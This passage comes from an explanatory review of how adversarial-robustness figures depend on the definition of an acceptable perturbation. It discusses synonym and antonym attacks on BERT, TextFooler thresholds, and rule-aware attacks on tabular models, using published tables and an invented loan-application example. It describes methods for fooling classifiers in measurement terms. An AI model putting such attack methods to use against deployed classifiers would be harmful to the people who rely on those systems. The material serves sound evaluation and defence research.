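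A limit of 0.4 is too large, but a smaller one didn't remove the problem. Even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse on these digits than undefended ones. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, though models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. The measurements all come from MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. For ordinary photographs, they give examples of the mismatch between distance and meaning, but no comparable measurements.

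### Synonyms and antonyms

For text, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022, a different group from the one that wrote ROCKET) calls the two failures fickle and obstinate. A fickle model changes its answer when a synonym replaces a word, and an obstinate one keeps its answer when an antonym replaces a word. For example, when "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" becomes "What's the sameness…", an obstinate model still labels it a duplicate of a question about the difference.

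They tested several ways of training a model. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms during training, while A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training. Their own method pulls the synonym version closer to the original in the model's internal representation and pushes the antonym version away. The results below are for BERT on MNLI, the entailment dataset, and lower is better in both columns.

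| Training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made the model much less vulnerable to synonym attacks but somewhat more vulnerable to antonym attacks. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off for A2T, but their figures for BERT don't support this. A2T slightly lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT, and on a dataset of paired questions the rate fell from 44.9% to 36.3%. When they added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, SAFER showed a trade-off on the paired questions but no significant one on MNLI. So making a model resist synonym attacks doesn't always make it more likely to miss changes in meaning.

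The antonym figures also depend on true labels that nobody checked. Chen and colleagues assume that replacing a word with its antonym changes the correct label, but concede that it sometimes doesn't. In "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", replacing "great" with "bad" doesn't affect whether the speaker recommends going out. A model that keeps its answer there is correct but is counted as obstinate. Chen and colleagues say that antonyms changed the meaning most of the time, but don't report how many labels changed. Balanced training may partly teach a model to react to antonyms whether or not they change the label.

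Training on altered records could cause the same problem for tables. The glucose column spans at least 74 to 199 mg/dL, so if it is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of at least 37 mg/dL. A model trained to resist every such change would have to give the same answer for readings of 110 and 147, which lie on either side of the limit for normal glucose tolerance.

When Zhou and colleagues trained one network on LCSA's altered phishing records, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.1% to 88.9%. They measured accuracy against the original labels, so some of the gain could come from the network no longer responding to changes that should alter the label. Its accuracy on unaltered records fell only from 93.6% to 91.5%, so it does not give every record the same answer, but it could still miss some of those changes. The robust models in Tramèr and colleagues' study also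 classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

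## How much the definition changes measured robustness

Changing the definition of an acceptable perturbation can move a measured success rate by more than 80 percentage points. It can also reverse the ranking of models or attacks. Some of these changes reflect real differences in what an attacker can do, while others come only from how researchers count attempts that fail a check.

### One hundred loan applications

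Suppose an attack alters 100 loan applications that a model had classified correctly, and the model changes its answer on 80 of them. These numbers and those in the table are invented for illustration. Researchers then apply three checks in turn, removing applications that moved further than a distance limit, those that break a rule, and those whose true label has changed.

| Last check applied | Records left | Of those, answer changed | Success rate, removed records count as failed attacks | Success rate, removed records don't count at all |
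|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Distance limit | 70 | 55 | 55% | 79% |
| Feasibility | 50 | 38 | 38% | 76% |
| Label | 38 | 28 | 28% | 74% |

The bottom row gives two figures for the same experiment, 28% and 74%. This attack has a 28% chance of turning a given application into a genuine adversarial example. The 74% is the model's error rate on the altered records that pass all three checks, and it could rest on very few records. If only four had passed and the model had got three wrong, the rate would be 75%.

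The label check also removes two records on which the model should have changed its answer but didn't, a kind of mistake that neither success rate includes.

For text, *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes reporting a "real" success rate next to the usual one. The real rate is estimated by having people check whether the successful texts keep their meaning. In the loan example, the label check would lower the rate from 38% to 28%. A large gap between the two rates means many of the model's apparent errors were reasonable answers to inputs whose meaning had changed.

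Even 28% may understate the danger, because this attack didn't use the checks in its search. An attacker who knew the rules could search the other 72 applications for alterations that pass. A rule can therefore make a model look more robust when researchers apply it after the attack than when they build it into the attack.

### Raising the similarity thresholds for text

TextFooler and its stricter version, TFAdjusted, both apply their limits at every step of the search, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the limits themselves. TFAdjusted raises the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. Morris and colleagues chose 0.9 after showing people pairs of words and asking whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning.

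With that value fixed, they generated altered texts at five whole-text thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98, where readers on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, first for the two attacks and then for TFAdjusted without its word threshold, its whole-text threshold or its grammar check.

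| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No whole-text threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

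Attack success fell by 71 to 88 points. The word threshold accounts for most of the drop, and the grammar check hardly matters once the other two limits are in place. Without the word threshold, the attack succeeded most often on IMDB and least often on short film reviews, among the three sets of reviews. This fits the earlier point that a fixed whole-text threshold is more lenient for long texts.

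The definition of imperceptibility affected measured robustness far more than the search method did. On the short film reviews, Morris and colleagues ran the search methods from TextFooler and GeneticAttack under the same loose and strict limits. GeneticAttack's search succeeded in 95.0% of attacks under the loose limits and 12.0% under the strict ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler's.

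This also overturned a published ranking. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, but that was due to looser limits (a word threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for GeneticAttack) rather than a better search.

A weak search probably doesn't explain much of the drop in attack success against BERT under the strict limits. TextFooler's search averaged only 27 queries per review under those limits, so it might have stopped too soon. But GeneticAttack's search averaged more than 4,400 and succeeded only slightly more often.

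The 10.6% figure for the short reviews is less clearly right. Both searches replace single words, so neither tests faithful paraphrases of whole sentences. The word threshold also rejects some replacements that would be fine in context, because people rated the word pairs without context. On the other hand, the thresholds make texts acceptable only on average, and the altered Yelp reviews still averaged 3.94, just below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. The evidence supports their conclusion that BERT is fairly robust to careful synonym swaps, but we can learn little from it about other changes that keep the meaning.

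### Attacks that know the rules of a table

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares more than 200 neural networks on five datasets of feature records, covering phishing sites, loans, network traffic, malware and intensive care. Its main attack combines a gradient method with a genetic search, both of which try to satisfy the dataset's written rules. For comparison, it also runs attacks that ignore the rules. If an attack produces an infeasible record, the benchmark counts it as a failure and restores the original record.

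The table shows the share of phishing sites that five networks still recognised. None of the networks had any special training against attacks.

| Network | No attack | Attack ignores the rules | Attack follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

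A company that tested only with the attack that ignores the rules would choose RLN or TabTransformer, the two weakest networks against an attacker who follows them. On the Lending Club data, the attack that ignores the rules failed against all five networks, presumably because the records it produced broke the rules. The attack that follows the rules cut the share of bad loans that RLN correctly identified from 68.3% to zero.

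Testing only against the rule-blind attack can also lead to the wrong choice of defence. On the phishing data, RLN scored highest against that attack, at 92.6%, when trained with Cutmix, which creates extra records by mixing the columns of two records from the same class. Against the other attack, RLN with Cutmix scored only 8.6%. Its best result against that attack was 21.9%, still poor, using synthetic records from a generator called CTGAN.

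The two kinds of attack give more similar results once the networks have trained on adversarial examples. RLN then kept 56.6% against the rule-blind attack and 56.2% against the other. On the intensive care data, the correlation between the two results across models rose from 0.62 to 0.91. A simpler attack may therefore be good enough for comparing networks trained this way, at least on some datasets.

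The size of the distance limit also affects measured robustness. With adversarial training alone, TabNet recognised 91.8% of phishing sites under the standard $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. With a limit of 5 it recognised none, while a version also trained on synthetic or mixed records still recognised more than 40%. Simonetto and colleagues measured distance only in $\ell_2$, so their results show how much rules and budgets matter but don't compare $\ell_2$ with other norms, such as one that weights columns by an expert's attention.

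### Robust because it flags everything

Another weakness of TabNet's 91.8% is that *TabularBench* attacks only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing sites or loans the bank should refuse. A network can therefore score well by flagging too many inputs. After adversarial training, TabNet recognised 99.4% of unaltered phishing sites, but only 62.6% of the sites it flagged were phishing. Half the sites in the dataset are legitimate, so it must have flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones, up from about 5% before the training.

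In the intensive care data, the attacked class is patients who die, and one version of TabNet predicts death for every patient. Its robust accuracy is therefore 100%, although its ordinary accuracy is 9%. Simonetto and colleagues left such models out of their main findings and published the accuracy and precision of every model. But in 2024 their leaderboard could still rank models by robust accuracy alone. Among versions of STG for network traffic, the top entry had 98.3% robust accuracy and 1.3% precision, so nearly all of its alarms were false.

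Adversarial training cut the share of bad Lending Club loans that STG identified from 66.4% to 15.6% without an attack, and from 53.6% to 12.1% under one. The paper nevertheless states that such training improved robustness in every case. STG's overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 78.8% because it approved more loans and most borrowers repay.

### Success against imperceptibility

In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues tried to measure success and imperceptibility together. They ran five attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W and BIM, a close relative of PGD) on four models and eleven datasets. They also added random noise to the records, and called an attack effective or imperceptible if it beat the noise on that measure.

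DeepFool was mostly both effective and imperceptible. FGSM, PGD and BIM were effective but perceptible. C&W's results fell into two groups, both imperceptible but only one effective. On the Adult census data, nearly all the records from FGSM, PGD and BIM were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% of DeepFool's and 14% to 34% of C&W's.

These results suggest that attacks that minimise $\ell_2$ distance stay closer to the data, but three choices in the scoring make the four categories less informative than they appear.

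The success rate counts records that the model already misclassified, so an attack that changes nothing can still score above zero. Against logistic regression on a speech dataset called phoneme, C&W altered no columns, and its $\ell_2$ distance was zero. It could still be credited with the roughly 29% of records that the model misclassified without any attack. Part of C&W's "ineffective but imperceptible" group may therefore be attacks that returned the original record.

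The combined imperceptibility score can also understate how perceptible an attack is. It is a harmonic mean of the four metrics, which He and colleagues chose because low values pull it down, so that a deficiency in any one metric would show. But on these metrics low values are good. An attack that scores 0.01 on one metric and 0.9 on the other three has a harmonic mean of 0.04, while an attack that scores 0.2 on all four has a harmonic mean of 0.2. The first attack would count as much less perceptible, although it is far worse on three of the four metrics.

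The comparison covers FGSM, PGD and BIM only at a budget of 0.3, the value at which their success rates most often stopped rising. With a smaller budget, they would have altered the records less and fooled the models less often.

*TabAttackBench* also shows that a low success rate doesn't always mean a model is robust. As the budget grew, BIM's success against one transformer model fell from 100% to about 40% on a particle physics dataset. A larger budget can't hurt a real attacker, because it still allows every smaller perturbation. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues made BIM take smaller and more numerous steps, so the model had seemed robust only because the attack was overshooting.

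### Training on unrealistic perturbations

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on the unrealistic perturbations that a loose definition allows also protects a model against realistic attacks. They studied text classification, botnet detection and malware detection, and concluded that it can, but only under specific conditions. For text, they treated an example as realistic if it met Morris and colleagues' four groups of constraints. Unrealistic perturbations are usually easier to generate, but a developer who trains on them would still have to test the model against realistic attacks.

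Morris and colleagues had tried something similar with film reviews. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They trained BERT five times with each set added to the original reviews. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust to either attack. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. This difference in accuracy is weak evidence that realistic examples are better for training, because there were also only about a ninth as many of them.

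The TextFooler paper reported that training on its examples improved robustness, but Morris and colleagues found large differences between training runs and suspect that the earlier result came from a single lucky run.

For newer tabular models, measured robustness depends on the labelled examples supplied to the model as well as on the network. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are trained on large numbers of synthetic datasets, then classify a new record using labelled examples supplied alongside it, with no further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies attacks on the record being classified and defences that work through the labelled examples. Two banks could use the same model with different customers as examples and get different robustness figures, so anyone reporting a figure should specify the examples and whether the attacker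 can alter them.

APT, a variant of TabPFN, trains on "adversarial" synthetic data, but the aim is to handle unfamiliar datasets, not to resist attackers.

### What a robustness figure has to state

A figure such as "72% robust" is impossible to interpret without the following details:

- **Starting inputs.** Which class do they come from, and did the model classify all of them correctly before the attack? The report should also give the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs from every class, or a model that flags everything will look excellent.
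- **Observer.** This could be a loan officer, an ordinary reader, a piece of software or nobody. If people judged the inputs, the report should give their false alarm rate too.
- **Display.** Was it a side-by-side or a single-view test, and which columns could the observer see? For text, the report should also name the font.
- **Constraints.** It isn't enough to list them. The report also has to say whether the attack searched within them or whether researchers applied them afterwards.
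- **Thresholds.** The report should give the scaling and encoding of the columns with any distance, and the name of the encoder with any similarity score. It should also explain how researchers chose the value, especially if they chose it for its effect on the success rate.
- **Failed checks.** For each check, the report should give the number of inputs that failed it and say whether they counted as failed attacks, counted as successes or dropped out of the total.
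- **Search effort.** This includes the number of steps or queries, and ideally a test that success doesn't fall when the budget grows.

For the invented loan applications, an adequate report might read as follows. The model had correctly refused 100 applicants and correctly approved 90% of those who deserved a loan. The attack could change any column an applicant fills in, and it ignored the bank's rules while searching. Researchers rejected 30 records for exceeding an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5, with each column scaled from 0 to 1, and 20 more for breaking a rule. Two loan officers, who saw each remaining record alone, decided that 12 applicants now deserved approval. The model approved 28 of the other 38. With every rejected record counted as a failed attack, the success rate was 28%.

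A reader could calculate the 74% figure from the same report and would also know that nobody had asked the officers whether the records looked altered, so neither percentage measures whether the officers could perceive the perturbations.
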